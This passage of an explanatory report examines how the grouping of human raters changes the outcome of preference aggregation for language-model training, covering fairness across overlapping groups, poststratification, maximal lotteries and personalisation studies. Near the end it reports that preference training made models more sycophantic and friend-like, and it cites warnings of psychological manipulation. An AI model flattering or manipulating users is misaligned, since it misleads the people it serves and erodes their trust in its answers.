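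In the main test, a language model had to pick which of several films a user had watched next. The training data came from MovieLens, which records the viewing histories of about 6,000 people. The researchers sorted users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation rather than by their taste in films. They then replaced a growing share of the cluster labels with random ones and retrained the model each time.

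| Random cluster labels | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst clusters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| 25% | 75.2% | 11.7 |
| 50% | 74.3% | 12.0 |
| 75% | 73.9% | 18.7 |
| All | 72.0% | 18.4 |
| Standard method, no clusters | 71.9% | 12.5 |

The original clusters raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. The method lost little accuracy when half of the labels were random, which suggests that it tolerates moderate errors. When all the labels were random, the gain almost vanished, and the method treated the clusters less equally than the standard method did.

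This experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to testing how grouping alone affects training on human ratings of answers. The researchers kept the same users and viewing histories but changed the grouping, and the trained model's performance changed. However, they randomised the cluster labels of individual training examples, so one user could end up in several clusters. The reward also depended on which film the user had watched. The test therefore shows that a poor grouping can make a model less accurate, but not that it can reverse which of two acceptable answers training favours.

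Wang and colleagues also varied the number of clusters:

| Clusters | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.0% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 76.1% | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Gap (points) | 10.1 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 16.9 | 26.9 |

Accuracy hardly changed between five and 25 clusters, and the small differences could be due to chance. With 50 clusters, accuracy fell and the gap was nearly four times as large as with 20. The researchers attribute this to too little data in each cluster. If they measured the gap across all 50 clusters, chance could also explain some of the increase, because small clusters tend to produce more extreme results.

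### People who belong to several groups

The methods described so far put each person in a single group, but people have an age, a gender and a nationality all at once. Protecting groups defined by one characteristic at a time can leave groups defined by a combination of characteristics unprotected. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this problem and illustrated it with a program that approves only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, the program approves half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair by either characteristic alone. But it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

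The same thing can happen when a developer chooses between answers. In this hypothetical case, the four combinations are again equally common, and the percentages show how many people in each find an answer acceptable:

| | Black men | Black women | White men | White women | Lowest by race or gender | Lowest by combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | **50%** | 0% |
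| Answer 2 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | **45%** |

A worst-off-group rule selects answer 1 if the developer lists men, women, Black people and white people as the groups, and answer 2 if the developer lists the four combinations of race and gender.

Listing every combination of rater characteristics soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. A developer also cannot protect every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect program is unfair to the group made up of the people it gets wrong. Similarly, any answer that some people dislike has no support in the group made up of those people.

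A middle course is to protect every group of a certain kind, such as every combination of listed characteristics. Kearns and colleagues proved that even checking for unfairness across these groups can be as hard as a well-known learning problem that no efficient algorithm is expected to solve in every case. But ordinary machine-learning methods can work in practice. The team used simple regression to train fairly accurate classifiers with similar error rates across a very large set of groups defined by 18 characteristics.

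### A guarantee for every named group

Brodkey and colleagues apply the idea of overlapping groups to preference training. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, lets the language model answer users differently based on the groups they belong to. For each prompt, it learns lotteries, which are sets of probabilities for the possible answers.

If no groups overlapped, the developer could learn a separate lottery for each. When groups overlap, a woman over 45 might belong to one group that favours answer A and another that favours answer B, but she can receive only one lottery. Learning one for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K lotteries, with very little data for most of them.

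The method instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each named group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries for all the groups they belong to. When the user compares two answers, the method updates all of those groups. The finished system averages the mixtures from every stage of training.

Each group's distortion is the average benefit of the best single lottery for that group divided by the average benefit its members actually get. The method limits this ratio for every named group at once. As the number of comparisons grows, the limit approaches

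(b/2) × (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1)

Here b measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more, where benefits range from 0 to 1. At b = 4, someone who gets the full benefit from one answer and none from the other chooses the beneficial answer 98% of the time. The limit is then 2.07, so every group gets at least 48% of the benefit that its best lottery would provide. At b = 1, the limit is only 1.08.

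The formula reflects how choices understate strong preferences. An answer's winning margin (its chance of winning minus its chance of losing) rises by b/2 per unit of benefit when differences in benefit are small, but by an average of only (e^b − 1)/(e^b + 1) per unit over the largest possible difference. The limit is the first rate divided by the second. It is highest when choices are reliable, because many people with a slight preference can then outvote a few with a strong one.

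The limit can't be improved in general, since group labels might be unrelated to what people want. But it gets much closer to 1 if the members of a group share a favourite answer. In the 300-rater example, a system that treats each block separately could give A to block 1 and B to the others, and 259 people would get the answer they prefer. If blocks 1 and 2 form one group, giving each group its majority's choice satisfies only 199 people. A single answer for everyone satisfies at most 161.

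A guarantee for each group may not extend to the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues describe a case with three equally large types of users, who all benefit only from answer A. One group contains types 1 and 2, and the other contains types 2 and 3. If the system gives A only to type 2, each group gets half the possible benefit, but the population gets a third, because type 2 counts in both groups. Developers can avoid this by adding a group that includes everyone.

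The researchers tested the method on a public survey in which people tasted and rated four coffees. They used the ratings of 3,369 respondents to simulate one comparison per person, then trained on nine tenths of the comparisons and measured distortion on the rest. They named six groups: everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

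One comparison method was Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a single lottery that no other lottery would beat on average. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Method | Worst-group distortion, choices always follow ratings | Worst-group distortion, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries based on group membership | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.27 |
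| Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, one lottery for everyone | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Each coffee equally likely | 1.12 | 1.12 |

The new method clearly beat the other trained methods, but it was only slightly better than serving coffees at random. Learning one lottery for everyone made the worst-off group worse off than random serving did. For all respondents together, the methods barely differed, with distortions of 0.99 for the new method and 1.01 for both of the others. (The figure can fall below 1 because the benchmark is a single lottery, whereas the method can serve different people differently.)

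The theory doesn't explain these results, so the good performance is an experimental finding about one set of coffee ratings. When choices always follow the ratings, b is infinite and so is the limit on the error. Even at a finite b, the sample was too small for the guarantee to apply. By the paper's formula, with 95% confidence, the error for people aged 45 and over could be as large as 2.6, although a winning margin can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit on the error to 0.1 would take almost 200,000 comparisons from that group.

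The result also depends on which groups the researchers chose. They picked the coffee groups by judgment after looking at preferences in a separate sample of 375 respondents, and they had explored the full dataset before that. Three of the groups had preferences that ran against those of the whole sample, the situation in which a single lottery does worst. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to a question while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. This time the researchers used a fixed rule to pick the four groups least like the whole sample and one more typical group. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for Nash learning.

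Choosing unusual groups is a sensible way to test whether a method protects them, but it probably makes the method's advantage larger than it would be for typical groups. The worst-group figure is a maximum over the named groups, so adding more groups can raise it but not lower it.

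## What an aggregation that does not hinge on the grouping would need

A developer may want a preference target that stays the same however the raters are grouped, perhaps because no list of groups seems easy to defend. In the earlier examples, group boundaries affected the result because records were missing, each group reached its own decision before the developer combined them, people's weights changed, or groups judged different comparisons. Each of these problems has a remedy with its own drawbacks.

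### A record for each rater

A developer can check or undo a grouping only if the data include each rater's own choices and an identifier that links them. Many datasets lack this identifier. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the data available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. According to *PEBS* (2026), training that ignores who made each choice also confuses differences in how people use a rating scale with differences in answer quality.

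Records of each rater's choices also contain information that totals lack. If everyone chooses once, a 50–50 split looks the same whether raters are indifferent or firmly divided. Individual records can distinguish the two cases if each rater makes the same choice twice, because indifferent raters contradict themselves half the time and firm ones never do.

The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a more general result. A developer who collects only one comparison per rater can't tell which of two answers to choose under an egalitarian rule, but two comparisons per rater are enough, under mild assumptions, to work out the whole mix of preferences in the population.

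### Adding up before deciding

The developer should add up all the raters' choices before converting them into a winner or a score gap. Regrouping doesn't change the totals, so a majority vote, the Copeland rule or the log-odds formula then gives the same result however the raters are grouped.

In the example with 300 raters, adding up the counts first gives a score gap of −0.15, in favour of answer B, however the raters are grouped. This also works in federated training if each institution sends its counts instead of its winner.

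### Weights that belong to people

A pool of raters rarely matches the population a system will serve. Survey researchers correct for this kind of mismatch by weighting each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the pool, as in the earlier example with two types of annotator. They call the method poststratification and the groups cells. Eckman and colleagues point out that population shares usually come from official statistics or surveys, while developers may have to ask the raters about themselves.

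Once each person has a weight, regrouping can't change a weighted total. But the developer still has to choose the cells. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of younger graduates, younger non-graduates, older graduates and older non-graduates, and 100 raters compare answers A and B:

| | Raters | Prefer A | Share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger graduates | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Younger non-graduates | 20 | 4 | 20% |
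| Older graduates | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Older non-graduates | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Weighting by age gives the 60 younger raters, of whom 40% prefer A, the same total weight as the 40 older raters, of whom 70% do. The result is 55% for A. Other cells give other results:

| Cells used for weighting | Share preferring A | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | A |
| Age | 55% | A |
| Education | 44.8% | B |
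| Age and education | 47.5% | B |

All three weighted results describe the same population and use the same votes. They differ because the developer's choice of groups changes each rater's weight, which technically makes the differences composition effects. With poststratification, the grouping therefore affects the result through the weights instead of the voting rule.

The last row is the most accurate if the raters in each cell resemble the people they stand for. It also relies heavily on the ten older non-graduates, who each have a weight of 2.5, four times that of a younger graduate. If two of the six who chose B had chosen A, A would have won.

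### The cost of fine cells

When a share p of n randomly chosen raters prefer an answer, the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a 50% share, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 raters and 2 points with 500. Halving the error takes four times as many raters. A developer who divides 500 raters into 25 equal cells therefore has a fairly precise overall figure and 25 imprecise ones. The imprecision does little harm if the developer averages the cells with similar weights, but it matters if a few cells get large weights or if the developer picks a winner in each cell.

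Multilevel regression reduces the problem by estimating all the cells together and pulling small ones towards the overall average. In a simple version,

estimate for a cell = overall share + n / (n + k) × (cell share − overall share)

Here k is the variance within cells divided by the variance between them. If the overall share is 50% and cells typically differ from it by 10 points, k is about 0.25 / 0.01 = 25. When 70% of a cell's raters prefer A, the estimate is 59% for a cell of 20 raters and 69% for a cell of 500. The developer then weights the estimates by each cell's share of the population. The estimates are more stable, but they tend to understate how much small groups with unusual preferences differ from the overall share, because the formula treats much of that difference as chance.

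Petrova and colleagues combined the two techniques. Their age, ethnic and political categories form 96 combinations across the US and UK, but each of the 378 pairs of the 28 language models had only about 62 participants. The team therefore had good reason to estimate a separate adjustment for each characteristic. It estimated the typical size of the adjustments from the data and weighted them by census figures.

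The result still depends on which characteristics the team chose. Gender and education weren't among them, and if education matters as much as it does in the example above, the census weights can't correct for it. The team also averaged the adjustments as scores before converting them into win rates. Among the 300 raters, a similar averaging of score gaps gave results that depended on the grouping. The effect is probably small here, because the model is built on the assumption that large adjustments are unlikely. Averaging each cell's predicted choices instead would avoid this problem.

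### Comparisons that all groups share

Assigning comparisons to raters at random prevents a Simpson's reversal. Petrova and colleagues instead ran a separate tournament for each of 22 demographic groups and, for efficiency, let an algorithm choose the pairings with the least certain outcomes. Different groups therefore probably compared different pairs, and the fitted scores correct for this only as far as the statistical model describes people's choices well.

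The list of answers also needs to be balanced. In the colour example, red had the highest Borda score, with seven wins to blue's six. If the list gains a second blue that everyone ranks just below the first, the original blue wins 11 of its 15 individual comparisons and red wins nine. Blue then scores higher than red, although nobody has changed their mind.

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen in training. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It requires the developer to define how similar two answers are, and so to decide how to group answers instead of people.

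### What an invariant rule can't do

A rule that gives the same result however the raters are divided into groups can't favour a named group. To favour the speakers of a small language, for instance, a rule must sometimes give a different result because the developer has listed them as a group.

Among the 300 raters, 139 prefer A, and 99 of those 139 are in block 1. If the 139 were spread evenly across the blocks, a pooled count would give the same result. A developer who believes block 1 deserves protection needs a rule that treats these two cases differently, and such a rule must depend on where the block boundaries are.

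The developer could instead give the members of block 1 more weight. A would win the pooled count if each member counted about 1.23 times as much as any other rater. Later regrouping wouldn't change that result, but the weights themselves would favor block 1. The developer would at least have to state how large that advantage is, whereas under a worst-off-group rule it depends on where the other boundaries happen to be.

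### Protecting groups that nobody has named

Some rules identify like-minded people from the ratings themselves. *Proportional Representation in Artificial Intelligence* (Fazli and Alipour, 2026) describes the principle for committee elections. With n voters and k seats, any group of at least n/k voters with similar enough preferences should get a seat. If 300 raters fill three seats, the threshold is 100, so the 139 supporters of A should get a seat, whichever blocks they belong to. The rule doesn't use a partition, so regrouping can't change its result.

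*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to training. It replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of them. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward models that score the first answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For the 300 raters, models with 46.3% of the weight would score A higher and models with 53.7% would score B higher. The method needs these shares but no rater identifiers or groups.

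A small set of reward models is enough if some error is acceptable. In a simple version of the argument, the developer draws k raters at random and builds one reward model from each person's preferences. If a share p of all raters prefer the first answer in a pair, the share of reward models that prefer it estimates p with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, whether the pool contains 300 people or three million.

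Developers don't know anyone's full preferences, and the team proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally hard even for a single prompt. Their practical method trains one reward model on the observed shares, then trains each later one on the remaining error. They tested it on four datasets, one of which used model-based scores instead of human ratings. In many cases, two to four reward models matched the shares better than any single model could, and the gains levelled off at about six.

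That comparison somewhat favours the set of reward models, because it treats a single reward model as giving full support to whichever answer it scores higher, when an ordinary reward model's predicted probabilities can also reflect a close vote. The two approaches differ in the next stage, where a single score pushes one language model towards one answer, while a set of reward models can be used to train several language models with different leanings.

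Pairwise calibration can still fail a large like-minded group. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, so every pair splits 50–50. One reward model that ranks them B, A, C and another that ranks them C, A, B together reproduce all three splits. Yet neither model puts A first, although it is the favourite of half the raters.

Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that knowing what share of people prefer one answer to another, for each pair, isn't enough to determine people's favourites among larger sets. Better protection would require asking raters to rank all the answers or to pick the best of several.

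The team suggests three ways to use the trained models: show the user several answers, pick the model that fits the user's stated preferences, or choose a model at random in proportion to its weight. All three give up the idea of one best answer for everyone, which lets a developer protect sizeable minorities without dividing raters into groups. But who is protected depends on what people prefer, so a community whose members disagree with one another gets no special protection.

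### Maximal lotteries

A developer who wants one target for everyone can also make the target itself random. Let m(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z, minus the share who prefer z to y. A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability p(y) such that, for every answer z,

Σ p(y) × m(y, z) ≥ 0

On average, then, raters don't prefer any fixed answer to one drawn from the lottery. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it, as with blue in the colour example.

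Sometimes no answer beats every other answer by majority vote. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, three people rank colours so that red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that, under some basic technical conditions, only maximal lotteries meet two requirements:

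- If two separate electorates choose the same lottery, the combined electorate chooses it as well. This extends Young's consistency axiom to random results.
- Adding variants of an answer doesn't change the probabilities of the other answers, and the variants divide their joint probability as they would in a vote among themselves.

One reason they give for the first requirement is to prevent a central planner from dividing the electorate strategically. The requirement is also easy to check, because the margins m(y, z) for the combined electorate are the size-weighted averages of the margins in the two parts. So if the sum in the formula is at least zero in both parts, it is at least zero in the whole.

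The earlier case with nine raters shows how randomness helps. A tied for first in one group and won the other, yet C won under the Copeland rule when everyone voted together. Under maximal lotteries, the tied group's lottery gives each answer a one-third chance, and the other group's lottery always picks A. The two lotteries differ, so C's overall win doesn't break the requirement. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026), nine is the smallest number of voters for which this conflict arises under non-random rules with three answers.

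No rule without randomness meets both requirements. The Borda count meets the first but fails the second, as the second blue shows. Brandl and Brandt extended the theorem from shares of an electorate to finite numbers of voters. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible alternatives, which is nearly true of written answers.

The guarantee holds only if the developer calculates the lottery from everyone's pooled margins, because combining a separate lottery from each country would make the result depend on where the borders fall again. Halpern and colleagues add that although exact copies of an answer don't affect the other answers, near copies can, however close they are.

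For a developer, the main drawback is that a random draw may give two users opposite answers to the same question. This happens only when majority preferences form a cycle. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters and a standard political model, in which one option beat all the others in 98% of cases with three options and 59% of cases with 50. Cycles could therefore be fairly common among the many answers a language model can give.

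Brandl and colleagues accept that most people would object to a lottery for a presidential election but might welcome one for choosing where to have lunch. Language models already vary their wording and ideas between replies, so a lottery seems reasonable for recipes or story openings. It is harder to justify for moral advice, where a user might take the answer as a considered judgment.

Maximal lotteries also give minorities no special protection. With two answers they are the same as majority rule, so the 300 raters would get B every time. A rule that follows one randomly chosen rater would give A 46.3% of the time, but it fails the second requirement.

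Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery in training. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that when people choose reliably, its worst-case distortion is at most about half that of pooled reward training. That guarantee applies to the average over everyone, not to the worst-off group, which did poorly under Nash learning in the coffee experiment.

### Persons, communities or individual users

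Mathematics can show which rules depend on the grouping, but the choice between them also depends on whose preferences a model should serve.

The argument for giving each person equal weight is that individuals live with a model's answers, and each of them matters equally. Nobody gains or loses influence because officials merge two regions, and someone who belongs to five communities counts no more than someone who belongs to one. The rule is also easy to audit, since it needs only a stated population. Its weakness is that a minority whose members agree with each other on every prompt can still lose every time.

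One argument for giving countries or communities their own weight is that a pooled count lets people with no stake in a small country outvote its citizens on how a model describes their law, religion or customs. Many federations give small states extra seats in one chamber of parliament for a similar reason.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites research in which models asked what a wedding looks like mostly described Western customs. Recruiting raters more widely might fix part of this, but not if the people who know a custom remain a small share of the pool.

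Deciding which communities count is difficult. If each gets an equal vote, splitting one in two gives its members two votes. The argument for equal votes is therefore strongest when a community's boundary exists for reasons unrelated to the ratings and the answer being rated mainly concerns its members.

Gârbacea argues for a third option, in which each user's model learns that user's preferences. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% want caveats, no single target can suit everyone. A personalised model can serve the minority better without giving the majority worse answers. Personalised answers could satisfy all 300 raters in the earlier example, which no single answer can do.

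The best test so far suggests the practical gain is smaller. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited back 530 participants from 52 countries two years after they had rated answers for PRISM. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third was also trained to adapt to each participant's own ratings. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

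| Model | Chosen for the best opening answer | Average rating out of 100, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | – |
| Personalised prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training achieved three quarters of the improvement in ratings that personalised training did. The gap of about 1.5 points was statistically significant, but when participants ranked the models after the full conversations, the two didn't differ significantly in how often they came first. The researchers had thought that training on people who want contradictory things might make the model worse for each of them, but they found no sign of this "diversity alignment tax".

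This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that a pooled target serves nobody well. The average could hide large gains for people with unusual preferences. PRISM also has only about 46 ratings per person, and more might have helped. Pooled training may have personalised the model indirectly, because people with different tastes ask about different subjects. The poor result for prompts is weak evidence about the best current systems, since the researchers used small models and simple prompts, and the shorter replies explain much of the penalty.

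Both kinds of training also made the models act more sycophantically and more like a friend, by about half a point on ten-point scales. Participants rewarded both traits in their ratings. Personalisation could strengthen these traits, and Gârbacea also warns of filter bubbles and psychological manipulation. The proposed remedy is to personalise within safety limits that apply to everyone.

Someone has to set those limits, so the question of whose preferences count remains. It also remains for new users, because the personalised model in PRISM-X uses a generic profile learned from all the participants when it has no ratings from a user. On present evidence, the most defensible starting point for that shared profile is to weight each person equally, with openly stated extra weight for a community when an answer mainly concerns it.

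### An audit of the grouping

Developers who do use groups can measure how much the boundaries matter, much as researchers compare an electoral map with thousands of alternatives. The audit needs individual ratings, rater identifiers and several raters per comparison:

1. Fix the ratings and each rater's weight.
2. Before looking at any results, list the groupings that someone could reasonably have chosen, such as other age brackets or regions instead of countries.
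3. Generate at least 1,000 random groupings with the same number and sizes of groups as the real one.
4. Apply the actual aggregation rule under every grouping and record the preferred answer to each prompt.
5. Report how often the preferred answer differs from the one under the real grouping, separately for reasonable and random alternatives.

The three blocks of 100 raters can be left separate or merged in five ways in all. The table shows how often each rule selects A:

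| Rule | Groupings that select A |
|---|---|
| Mean share, weighted by size | 0 of 5 |
| Mean share, equal group weights | 1 of 5 |
| Group winners, weighted by size | 2 of 5 |
| Mean score gap, weighted by size | 2 of 5 |
| Highest support in the least satisfied group | 2 of 5 |

Comparing a grouping with random ones helps to explain such switches. When group winners decide the outcome, merging blocks 1 and 2 makes A win. If the developer assigned the 300 raters at random to one group of 200 and one of 100, A would win only about 3% of the time. A's win after the merger is therefore unusual, and it arises because preferences follow the block boundaries. If random groupings changed the winner just as often, the likelier causes would be a close vote or groups that are too small.

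A single flip rate can mislead. Many flips may involve answers that raters like almost equally, so the audit should also report the pooled margin for each prompt that flips. It should report the direction of the flips too, because flips that all favour the same kind of answer don't cancel out.

Comparing the flip rate with the effect of changing the raters also helps. The developer can draw new pools at random from the existing raters, allowing repeats, and see how often the preferred answer changes. If new pools change 10% of the preferred answers and new groupings change 2%, recruiting more raters would help more than redrawing the groups.

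For pooled training with fixed weights, the flip rate should be exactly zero, so the audit can also be used to check the software. It does not require training a new model. Developers could then retrain a small reward model under the few groupings that change the most answers, to see whether the differences remain.
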